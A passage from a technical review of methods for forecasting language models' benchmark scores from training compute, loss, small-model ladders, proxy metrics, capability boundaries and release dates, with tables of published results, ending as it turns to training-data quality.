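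Even with a good exam, nobody outside the companies could repeat the 2020–2023 calculation for the current leading models. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only some of the models in its benchmark database. The largest training run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4 and more than ten times what the expert score on MMLU seems to have required in 2023. Grok 4 is only 35th on Vals AI's list for GPQA Diamond, with 88.1%. The models above it may have used more compute than anyone has disclosed, used less compute more efficiently, or reasoned for longer before answering, and it is impossible to tell which from their scores. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to leading closed models on GPQA Diamond, but they could include only models whose compute had been disclosed or estimated by outsiders.

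## Predicting scores within one training recipe

Undisclosed compute is a problem only for outsiders, because a developer knows how much compute its own models used. The developer can train a series of small models (a ladder) with the same data, architecture and training procedure, changing only the scale. It can then fit a curve to their scores and extend the curve to a large model it has not yet trained.

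Accuracy can be predicted from loss much more accurately when the training recipe stays fixed. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted standard curves of accuracy against loss to one set of training runs. The curves' errors were about four times as large on runs with different training text, model sizes and architectures as on repeat runs of the same recipe with a new random seed.

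OpenAI published an early forecast of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI fitted a power law to models trained with about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI also noted that results on individual problems can get worse with scale while the average improves smoothly.

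The first exam forecasts were more limited. According to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, they covered either an average over many tasks or one test, ARC Challenge, which Meta forecast for Llama 3. They also used at least 5% of the compute of the model they were predicting. An average is easier to forecast than a single exam because errors in opposite directions cancel. Neither kind of forecast is good evidence about MMLU.

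### From compute to loss, then from loss to score

The same paper describes how the Allen Institute for AI used a ladder of smaller models to try to forecast scores on individual tests for OLMo 2 7B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2 13B, trained on 5 trillion. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The 16 models used $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in total, less than 1% of the compute used to train the two OLMo 2 models.

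The researchers repeat a two-step method for every test. In the compute-to-loss step, they measure each small model's task loss, which is its average loss on the text of the correct answers, divided by the answers' length in bytes. They then fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for pretraining loss to these measurements, with new constants.

In the loss-to-score step, they plot score against task loss for about 1,400 checkpoints of the same small models and fit a sigmoid, with the score rising as the loss falls. To forecast a large model's score, they use the first formula to predict its loss from its size and number of training tokens, then use the sigmoid to convert that loss into a score. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 worked the same way, but only for models with the mix of size and data that minimises loss.

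The largest model in the ladder used about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolate to about 80 times that compute for the 7B model and 200 times for the 13B.

| Test | 7B, forecast | 7B, actual | 13B, forecast | 13B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
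| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| ARC Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The forecasts for the first four tests are within about 2 points of the actual scores, and the MMLU forecasts are within 0.6. For the other four, the average error is 6.9 points. The researchers had already dropped BoolQ and WinoGrande because the small models' scores on them did not rise steadily, so the method worked well on four tests out of ten.

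The MMLU result is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it is for the cloze score. Published MMLU scores normally use answer letters, and the two scores differ by 12 points for OLMo-7B-0424.

Loss can be predicted very accurately from training compute. The Marin Community trained a series of models called Delphi, with budgets from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP, and preregistered a forecast of the largest model's loss. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description page of one of the smaller models, the forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and needed 300 times less compute than the run.

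The accuracy of a loss forecast depends heavily on how the curve is fitted, though. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts of the loss of Delphi's seven largest runs, all at $10^{21}$ FLOP or more. The Marin team's own forecast was off by an average of 0.018 nats, while a formula of the type used by Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, was off by 0.149. An error of 0.149 nats would make a score forecast useless. On the curve sketched earlier for the Gopher models, MMLU rises from 44% to 75% as the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9 nats, or about 3 points per 0.01 nats.

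Part of the problem, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits*, is that very different curves can fit the same ladder almost equally well. They took four published ladders, including Llama 3's, and looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure finds. Extended to 300 times the largest run, these curves gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed 14-fold on one ladder and up to 146-fold on another. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit. But even on artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit gave estimates that differed 75-fold.

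### From compute straight to score

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skip the loss. They correct each small model's score for guessing, which gives $Q'$, and use the formula $-\log Q' = A/C^{\alpha}$ from the earlier discussion of S-shaped curves. Taking logarithms again turns it into a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

$$\log(-\log Q') = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

Suppose a four-option exam gives scores of 40% at $10^{21}$ FLOP and 55% at $10^{22}$. Corrected for guessing, these scores become $Q'$ values of 0.2 and 0.4, so $-\ln Q'$ falls from 1.61 to 0.92, a factor of 0.57. Another tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.57 again, to 0.52, which gives a $Q'$ of 0.59 and a forecast score of about 70% at $10^{23}$ FLOP.

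They tested this on 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They fitted the line to runs of between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Over 12 tests, which did not include MMLU, the error averaged 2.0 points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K.

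They also tried the two-step method on their own runs. Its average error was 4.4 points with a straight line from loss to accuracy and 4.7 with a sigmoid, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula in the same comparison. They attribute the larger error to mistakes in the predicted loss carrying over into the score. The two-step curves also fitted the small models slightly worse on average, so that may not be the only reason.

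The Allen Institute researchers found the opposite on MMLU and HellaSwag, where predicting accuracy from the task loss gave better forecasts than predicting it directly. Both results can be right, because the studies used different data and extrapolated over very different distances. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated to 6.7 times the compute, while the Allen Institute researchers extrapolated to 80 to 200 times. An error in a line's slope matters more the further the line is extended, so we shouldn't expect Krajewski and colleagues' 2-point error to hold for a model with 100 times the compute.

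Both kinds of forecast also hold only for a given mixture of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on C4 web text alone, scores on eight tests still followed the direct formula, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance.

### Why single exams resist prediction

The loss-to-score step assumes that two models with the same loss on the correct answers will get the same score. But the score also depends on the wrong options, which the task loss doesn't measure. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this could affect one question with cloze scoring.

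| Model | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two together | Correct answer's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | Right |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 50% | Right |

The probability of the correct answer triples at each step, so its logarithm rises by the same amount each time. But the medium model has also learned that one wrong answer is a plausible thing to say about the topic, and the probability of that answer has risen faster. The correct answer's share of the probability across the options therefore falls, and the medium model misses a question that the small model got right.

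Real models do this too, which is why the share of ARC Challenge questions that closely track compute fell from about 90% to about 40% in Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 results once the calculation included the wrong options. Most of the loss in predictability happens before the answers are marked right or wrong, so a better final metric cannot fully repair the forecast.

An exam score averages over many questions, so much of this irregularity cancels out if different questions behave irregularly at different scales. It does not cancel if larger models get better at rejecting wrong options in general. A curve fitted to small models would then underestimate a large model's score, even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

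The forecasts for ARC Challenge were too low in this way. Even when the Allen Institute researchers used the two large models' actual task losses instead of the predicted ones, the forecasts were about 4.7 points too low for the 7B model and 3.5 points too low for the 13B. The rest of the 10- to 11-point errors came from predicting too high a loss. The test has 1,172 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance variation in the questions does not explain the misses.

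Wrong options are probably not the only cause. Including them in the loss improved the forecasts on some tests but not on MMLU. Scores on the two ARC tests also varied more between neighbouring checkpoints than scores on the well-predicted tests, which makes any curve fitted to them less certain.

### Richer signals than the average loss

Two projects from 2026 replace the average loss with more detailed information about a model's predictions. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well a model predicts each token of a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model). It computes ten statistics, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most probable, and averages each in eight ways, for example with extra weight on rare tokens. For each test, it then chooses whichever of the 80 resulting proxy measures extrapolates best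 within the early part of training.

They tested this on OLMo-3-7B by fitting curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicting scores at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much compute. On MMLU, the error was 0.1 points with the chosen proxy, 3.6 with the loss on ordinary web text, and 5.8 with compute alone. Over ten tests, the average error was 2.4 points with the proxy, 5.9 with the web text loss, and 5.5 with compute alone.

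The 0.1 comes from a single prediction and must be partly luck. The proxy was the best of the three predictors on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the curve based on compute was almost exactly right. The 18-fold test also covers only the step from proxy to score. The researchers separately tested whether the proxy itself can be forecast, and found that it followed a smooth power law over about a fourfold increase in compute. Because all the checkpoints come from one run of one model, the results do not show whether a small model's curve would predict a large model's score.

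Hu and colleagues trained a neural network with 19.5 million parameters to forecast scores. Its training data came from 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 sets of training text. Each run included 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 curves of accuracy over training. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, then predicts the rest of the curve. It also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

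The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids of accuracy against loss, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids the true loss at every later checkpoint. This is mostly a result about MMLU, since 57 of the 66 tasks are MMLU subjects. On those subjects, the average error was 2.0 points for the network and 3.6 for the sigmoids. Always predicting the average score from the training runs would have given an error of 3.9 points, so knowing the exact future loss hardly helped.

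The token probabilities added little on MMLU either. A version of the network given only the early scores had an error of 2.1 points. Most of the gain on MMLU seems to come from training on thousands of other curves and having the start of the new one. The forecast is therefore useful for deciding whether to finish a run, but less useful for deciding whether to start one. It covers at most a fivefold increase in compute.

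### Forecasting the rise above chance

Wu and Lo object that forecasts like these are fitted to models that already score above chance. Extending a rising curve is much easier than predicting where a flat one will start to rise.

The objection applies to Krajewski and colleagues, who excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. They acknowledge that their forecasts are reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task.

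The Allen Institute researchers avoided the flat start by using cloze scores, which are informative even for small models. They note that models need several billion parameters to handle lettered questions. Their largest ladder model had 1.3 billion, so the ladder could not have shown when the ordinary MMLU score would rise.

The proxy forecasts start from a 7-billion-parameter model, and on HellaSwag all three curves fitted its early scores well, so the forecasts had a trend to extend. Hu and colleagues' network could in principle learn from complete curves to predict when a flat one is about to rise. But it was trained only on curves from models with at most 1 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 1B still scored close to chance on lettered MMLU after 4 trillion tokens.

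*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts the rise in GSM8K scores on the Delphi ladder, where models trained with less than $10^{22}$ FLOP score 0.5% to 2% and the model trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP scores 25.9%. The method makes the test easier by an adjustable amount $H$, so that small models score above zero and there is a trend to fit.

They tried three kinds of hint. One shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. The third, which was the most accurate on this ladder, lets a stronger model with the solution in its prompt influence the choice of each token. At every step, the program adds $H$ times the stronger model's scores for the possible next tokens to the small model's own scores, so $H = 0$ gives the ordinary test.

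They then fit one curve to all the small models at all hint levels, with $z$ again the base-10 logarithm of compute:

$$\text{score} = \max\big(F,\; L + (U - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 z + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

$F$ is the flat floor, and $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. Compute and hints enter as a sum, so one unit of hint has the same effect as $\beta_2/\beta_1$ orders of magnitude of compute. Giving a small model more hints therefore raises its score along the same curve that larger models follow without hints. This means small models can be used to measure the whole rise, and setting $H$ to zero shows where it falls on the compute axis.

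This method predicted the score at $10^{23}$ FLOP to within 3 points using only models trained with $10^{20}$ FLOP or less. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the fit included models up to $10^{22}$ FLOP.

The two-step method failed when van Adrichem and colleagues fitted it to the small models alone. It predicted scores of about zero for the larger models and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points, because the loss-to-score sigmoid had only near-zero scores to fit. The Marin team's solution is to fit that sigmoid to stronger models from other developers. This gave a good sigmoid, but the forecasts were still poor, because the largest model sits near the steepest part of the curve, where a small error in predicted loss changes the score a lot. The approach also requires that other developers have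 already built models that strong.

This forecast was a test in hindsight, unlike Marin's loss forecast, because the largest Delphi model already existed. Its accuracy also depended on training each small model with several random seeds. The average error across nine choices of which models to fit was 3.3 points, but it was 10.2 points with a single seed per budget.

Forecasts for families of finished models such as Qwen and Gemma used the simpler hints, which show part of the solution. Ordinary sigmoids sometimes failed badly on these families. One fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which score near zero on AIME (a mathematics competition), predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scores about 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

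For the rise on lettered MMLU, the nearest equivalents are Snell and colleagues' forecasts from finetuned checkpoints and Wu and Lo's own forecast. The first needed models with about a quarter of the compute at which scores rose above chance, and the second works only with models close enough to the rise. Hints might allow forecasts from models further below the rise, but they have to separate models that score the same without them. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that a hint is useless for forecasting if its effect depends only on the model's ordinary score. Removing one wrong option at random would therefore be useless for models that guess, since it lifts all of them from 25% to 33%, whatever their size. Showing part of a worked explanation might do better, but Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only questions with written answers.

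## Predicting scores across model families and over time

A developer that has trained a series of small models of increasing size can often forecast the score of a larger model made by the same recipe to within a few points. Outsiders don't have such a series, and although they can usually estimate how much compute a model used, they know much less about its data, architecture and tuning, which also affect its score.

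*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, lists MMLU scores for 77 public base models and training compute for most of them. These six used similar amounts of compute.

| Base model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10²³ | 30.9% |
| Falcon 40B | 2.4 × 10²³ | 57.0% |
| LLaMA 30B | 2.7 × 10²³ | 58.5% |
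| Gemma 7B | 2.5 × 10²³ | 66.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 2.5 × 10²³ | 67.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 69.4% |

BLOOM used the most compute and scored 38 points below Qwen1.5 14B. Its developers trained a very large model on little text, but Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives it a loss only about 0.03 nats higher than Qwen1.5 14B's. That corresponds to about ten points on the curve fitted earlier to the Gopher models, so most of the gap must come from other differences, such as BLOOM's multilingual training text.

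Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured this scatter for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They corrected the models' MMLU-Pro scores for guessing, giving a score $y$ between 0 and 1, and fitted

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{developer}} + \varepsilon$$

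where $C$ is training compute, $\delta$ and $\nu$ are adjustments for release period and developer, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. Compute explained 32% of the variation. All the terms together left 47% unexplained.

Among models from the ten main developers, a model's score is hard to predict even from its compute, developer and release period. After adjusting for these factors, a model at the 90th percentile performs as well as one at the 10th percentile with 41 times the compute. With the estimated $\beta$ of 0.79, if a typical model scores about 55% on MMLU-Pro, the 10th and 90th percentiles are at roughly 42% and 69%.

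### Extrapolating from GPT-3 and PaLM

In 2020, Lukas Finnveden, whom Ruan and colleagues cite as a forerunner, tried the simplest approach by drawing one curve through the existing models and extending it. Finnveden put GPT-3's scores on more than 20 benchmarks on a scale from chance to a guess at the highest possible score, then plotted them against loss. Later versions added PaLM, used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to convert each model's size and data into a loss, and fitted sigmoids to the scores.

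PaLM 2 and GPT-4, both released in 2023, tested these curves, but neither developer had published the compute. For PaLM 2, Finnveden relied on a press leak of 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (340 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Allowing for how well Google had split the compute between model size and data, Finnveden thought the equivalent figure could be anywhere from $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$. PaLM 2's average score was slightly above the trend at the low figure and slightly below it at the high one.

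Finnveden used Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the benchmarks in the plot. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC Challenge, below it on WinoGrande and DROP (reading comprehension with arithmetic), and on it for HellaSwag. Its average was on trend, which Finnveden found slightly disappointing because two years of better algorithms and tuning should have put GPT-4 above a curve based on older models.

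This is weak support for extrapolation. Averaging four benchmarks hides errors in opposite directions, scores on all four were close to the maximum, and MMLU was not among them. The compute figures were also so imprecise that PaLM 2 was almost certain to fit the trend. Finally, a sigmoid is symmetric, so a curve fitted mostly to GPT-3 models predicts how fast later models approach the maximum score from how fast the GPT-3 models rose above chance. These two rates need not be related.

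### Shared skills and family efficiency

Ruan and colleagues start from the scatter instead of averaging over it. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. They propose that every model has a few underlying capabilities, that scores on all benchmarks depend on these capabilities in the same way for every family, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities:

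$$S_m = \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score}_m = \sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + \alpha)$$

$S_m$ is the short list of capabilities of model $m$, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ depend on its family $f$. The numbers $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend on the benchmark and are the same for all families.

To find the capabilities, they tabulated the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of benchmark scores that account for most of the variation. The first combination, roughly a general average, accounts for nearly 80% of it, and the first three together account for about 97%. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third programming.

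Within each of 12 families, the first capability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope differed a great deal between families. Ten times the compute raised the capability by 0.52 for Llama 2 but only 0.13 for OPT, an earlier Meta family. Differences in efficiency may not explain all of this gap. Even the largest OPT model, at $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, scored 27% on MMLU, so the MMLU part of the average had hardly begun to rise.

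They then express every model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This puts BLOOM and Qwen on the same axis, so one sigmoid can be fitted to all the models.

In the hold-out test, the curves were fitted to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B ($8.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP) and used to predict the scores of the other 30. The test used four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. The errors below are the square roots of the published mean squared errors, in points on a 100-point scale.

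| Task | Error predicting from compute | Error predicting from capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Persian question answering | 14 | 6 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues lowered the cut-off to a quarter of the usual compute, because too many models below the usual cut-off had near-perfect scores. They also removed the GSM8K maths problems from the table of benchmarks. With so many models on one axis, the supposedly sudden rises in scores look like smooth sigmoids. The predictions also held up on 20 models released after Ruan and colleagues published their curves, including Llama 3.1 405B.

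However, the better column predicts from the model's scores on other benchmarks, not from compute, so somebody has to train and test the model first. Ruan and colleagues clarified this two months after the paper came out, and they list as a limitation that the method does not carry over directly to pretraining. MMLU is also one of the inputs, so the test can't show whether anyone could have forecast the MMLU curve. The column that does use compute has errors of 11 to 35 points.

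*Sloth* (Polo, Somerstep et al., 2024) narrows this gap by using one trained model per family. It assumes that skills improve with parameters and training tokens at the same rate in every family, but that each family has its own starting level for each skill, which reflects everything from data quality to tuning. Testing the smallest model of a new family fixes the starting levels, and the shared rates are then used to predict the larger models' scores. In tests on 12 benchmarks that held out one family at a time, the method often beat curves based on compute alone. On some benchmarks, giving every family the same starting level worked nearly as well, but in most cases the method still needs at least one model from the family.

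Polo and colleagues also found that the skill behind MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA depended mainly on model size and only slightly on the number of training tokens. Two models trained with equal compute could therefore score differently because one was larger and trained on fewer tokens. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found no single scaling law for all skills, with patterns that differed between skills, benchmarks and model families. It also gives a range for each prediction, which seems wise given the scatter.

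### The best score at a given compute

Instead of predicting each model's score, a forecaster can predict how well the best models do, which Zhang and colleagues call a capability boundary. They collected about 5,000 post-trained open-weight models from a public leaderboard and tested about 2,400 more themselves. They placed each model on the horizontal axis by the pretraining compute of its base model.

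Their boundary is the 0.98 quantile, the score that only 2% of models at a given compute exceed. If 200 developers each tune the same base model, four of the results should lie above it. To fit the sigmoid to this level and not to the average, they use the pinball loss. For a model whose score is $r$ above the boundary (negative if below), the penalty is

$$\rho(r) = \begin{cases} 0.98\,r & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ -0.02\,r & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

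A model one point above the curve costs 49 times as much as a model one point below it. The curve therefore settles where about 49 models lie below it for each one above. (They smooth the corner at zero so that the fit is easier to compute.)

They chose a quantile over the maximum because the maximum depends on how many tuned versions of a base model people have made. If one base model has 600 tuned versions and another has 12, the first will probably have the higher maximum even if the two are equally good. A single outlier can also set the maximum. One tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 48% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, while the next best tuned version scored 8%.

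These are the boundaries at $10^{24}$ FLOP, along with how each one behaved over time.

| Benchmark | Boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | Stable from one period to the next? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 82.8% | Some movement |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 53.9% | No |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 53.5% | Yes |
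| GPQA | 42.4% | Yes |

Corrected for guessing, these scores imply that the best models of this size can answer about half of the MMLU-Pro questions and about a quarter of the GPQA questions.

The curves have less support than the number of models implies, because tuned models that share a base also share a compute value. In the data up to June 2024, ten base models have ten or more tuned versions each, and two of them, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, account for about 70% of those versions. Llama 3 70B has 26 and Qwen2 72B has 12. Two percent of 12 is less than one model, so at high compute the boundary depends on a few good scores and on the assumption that the curve is a sigmoid.

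### Testing the boundary over time

If recipes keep improving, a boundary fitted to earlier models should be too low for later ones. To check, Zhang and colleagues split the leaderboard models into four periods, ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted the boundary on each period and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that both periods covered.

The main measure is coverage error, the share of new models below the old boundary minus the intended 98%. For MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, it stayed within 2 points. This is a loose standard, because coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the error can never be above +2 points, and an error of −2 points means that 4% of new models beat the boundary instead of 2%. But the pinball loss, which also depends on how far scores are from the boundary, was stable for the same four benchmarks.

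On MATH Level 5, more new models beat the old boundary than expected, most clearly in the earliest test. IFEval scores drifted the same way, but less. In a separate fit against model size, the estimated MATH Level 5 boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, in March 2026. A table predicting mathematics scores from compute would have been out of date within months.

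Averaged over all six benchmarks, the sigmoid had a calibration error (the average size of the coverage error) of 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for a more flexible rising curve and 3.6% for a horizontal line that ignores compute. Calibration error understates the gain from knowing compute because it doesn't measure how far the line is from the scores. For example, if the horizontal line is at 60% and the best 1-billion-parameter models reach only 20%, the line is 40 points too high for those models. But they all lie below it, so their coverage is 100% and the coverage error is only 2 points. On the pinball loss, the sigmoid beat the horizontal line by about 21%.

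The tests from one period to the next predict scores only a few months ahead. The extra 2,400 models extend the test to March 2026 and include newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Nearly all of them still scored below the old boundaries, again except on MATH Level 5, where scores exceeded the boundary mainly at high compute. This is good evidence that the boundaries for knowledge exams were not too low, but boundaries that were too high would also have passed.

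Mertens and colleagues provide a partial check with a different method. They estimate that better shared methods cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by 7.5 times between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. All of the measured gain came by the middle period, since the adjustment for that period (0.70) is as large as the one for the last (0.69). That fits a boundary that has hardly moved since mid-2024. They also found no significant change over time in the slope of score against compute, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 25% change.

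On the previous version of the leaderboard, MMLU, an older exam, was the only one of six benchmarks where more compute still clearly raised the boundary by the third period. The curves for the other five were stable only because their scores had saturated.

### What the boundary can forecast

The best attainable score is more predictable than any one model's score, partly for statistical reasons. A base model is a single attempt, and a poor choice of data or an answer format it handles badly can put it below a smaller rival. The top of a large group of tuned models discards most such failures. Zhang and colleagues found that base models' scores often fell as compute rose, whereas the boundary for post-trained models seldom did. (On MMLU-Pro the base models were already close to the boundary, so tuning adds little there.)

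A developer with $10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute can treat 56% on MMLU-Pro as a sensible target for a competitive open-weight model. It is a poor prediction of the developer's own score, because by definition 98% of the models in the data did no better.

It is also not a forecast of the frontier, because the tests never extended a curve beyond the compute range of the data, and most of the data come from small models tuned by outsiders. A new kind of recipe can raise scores at the same compute. Qwen 3.8 27B, which reasons before it answers, scored about twice the GPQA boundary for $10^{24}$ FLOP, though it probably used only two or three times that compute. Zhang and colleagues expect such shifts and would refit the boundary when they occur, which helps with monitoring but not with prediction.

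### Undisclosed compute and release dates

Few developers disclose the compute of their leading models, so these predictions are hard to test at the frontier. Among frontier models with known compute, Zhang and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores rose clearly with compute, but they found no gain from compute on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of AIME. Because developers choose what to disclose, the missing models may differ systematically from those included.

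Mertens and colleagues filled the gap with estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They attribute 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best model in their last period, to compute. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, eight times the compute of Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knows of. With that figure, their equation implies that GPT-4.5's efficiency relative to OpenAI's other models was roughly 40 times lower than Llama 2 70B's relative to Meta's other models. Either OpenAI got unusually little out of the compute or the estimate is far too high, and the score alone doesn't show which.

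They repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on these estimates and still found compute to be the main driver at the frontier. But the top model in that version, DeepSeek V3, is listed at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, which matches $6ND$ with all 671 billion of its parameters. DeepSeek V3 uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so its real figure is nearer $3 \times 10^{24}$. Random errors in compute estimates scatter points along the compute axis and make a fitted curve flatter than the true one, while errors that affect only the largest models bend the top of the curve.

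Release dates are always public and are a usable substitute for training compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA. They repeatedly fitted each method to older models and used it to predict the scores of newer ones. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. The others first predicted a general measure of ability, either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. These are the typical errors, in percentage points, for the best models at each point in time.

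| Starting from | Straight to score | Through people's votes | Through the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best forecast of the leading models' scores, but its error was still about four times the 2 points that Krajewski and colleagues achieved within one training recipe. Very few models count as the best of their time, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models, compute did better than date (an error of 10.2 points against 14.6), because a release date doesn't indicate a model's size.

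Release date predicts frontier models' scores because training compute has grown steadily and training recipes have steadily improved. Pimpale and colleagues used date for their forecasts because training compute was no longer public for most leading models. A forecast by date assumes that spending keeps growing at its past rate, so it will be too high if that growth slows once training runs reach their practical maximum length.

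## Data quality, exam-targeted data and contamination

Two models of the same size, trained with the same compute, can score more than 20 points apart on MMLU because their training text differs.

Training text can raise a score at fixed compute in three ways. Text that is better overall reduces the compute a model needs to reach any given score on most exams. Text that resembles a particular exam raises scores on that exam and similar ones, but can lower scores on other tests. Leaked exam questions raise the score only on those questions, so the gain disappears when researchers test the model on new questions in the same style. These categories overlap because developers usually use exam scores to decide which text is better.

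### Better text

An early, often-cited case is Meta's LLaMA 13B, which scored 46.9% on MMLU in 2023, three points more than GPT-3 175B. Meta trained it on a trillion tokens, using about $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. But Meta also split its compute better between model size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which ignores text quality, predicts a loss of 2.02 for LLaMA 13B and 2.00 for GPT-3, so the better split alone could explain most of the reduction in compute.

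To isolate the effect of text, researchers must train the same model on the same number of tokens from different sources. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues did this with 15 trillion tokens of web text (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, and kept every page the classifier graded 3 or higher. The pages they kept form FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

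They then trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens ($3.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP) from each version. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu had already reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best public dataset, needed about 300 billion. By that measure the filter saved about eight times the compute. (Scores this far above chance at $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP suggest that the grader compared answer texts, not letters.)

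In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison using multiple-choice questions. They fixed the training recipe and varied only how they filtered a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text. Their best filter was a simple classifier based on single words and word pairs, trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from a mix of instruction-following examples and popular Reddit explanations. They kept the 10% of pages it scored as most similar to that mix. The table compares models trained on this text, called DCLM-Baseline, with other models.

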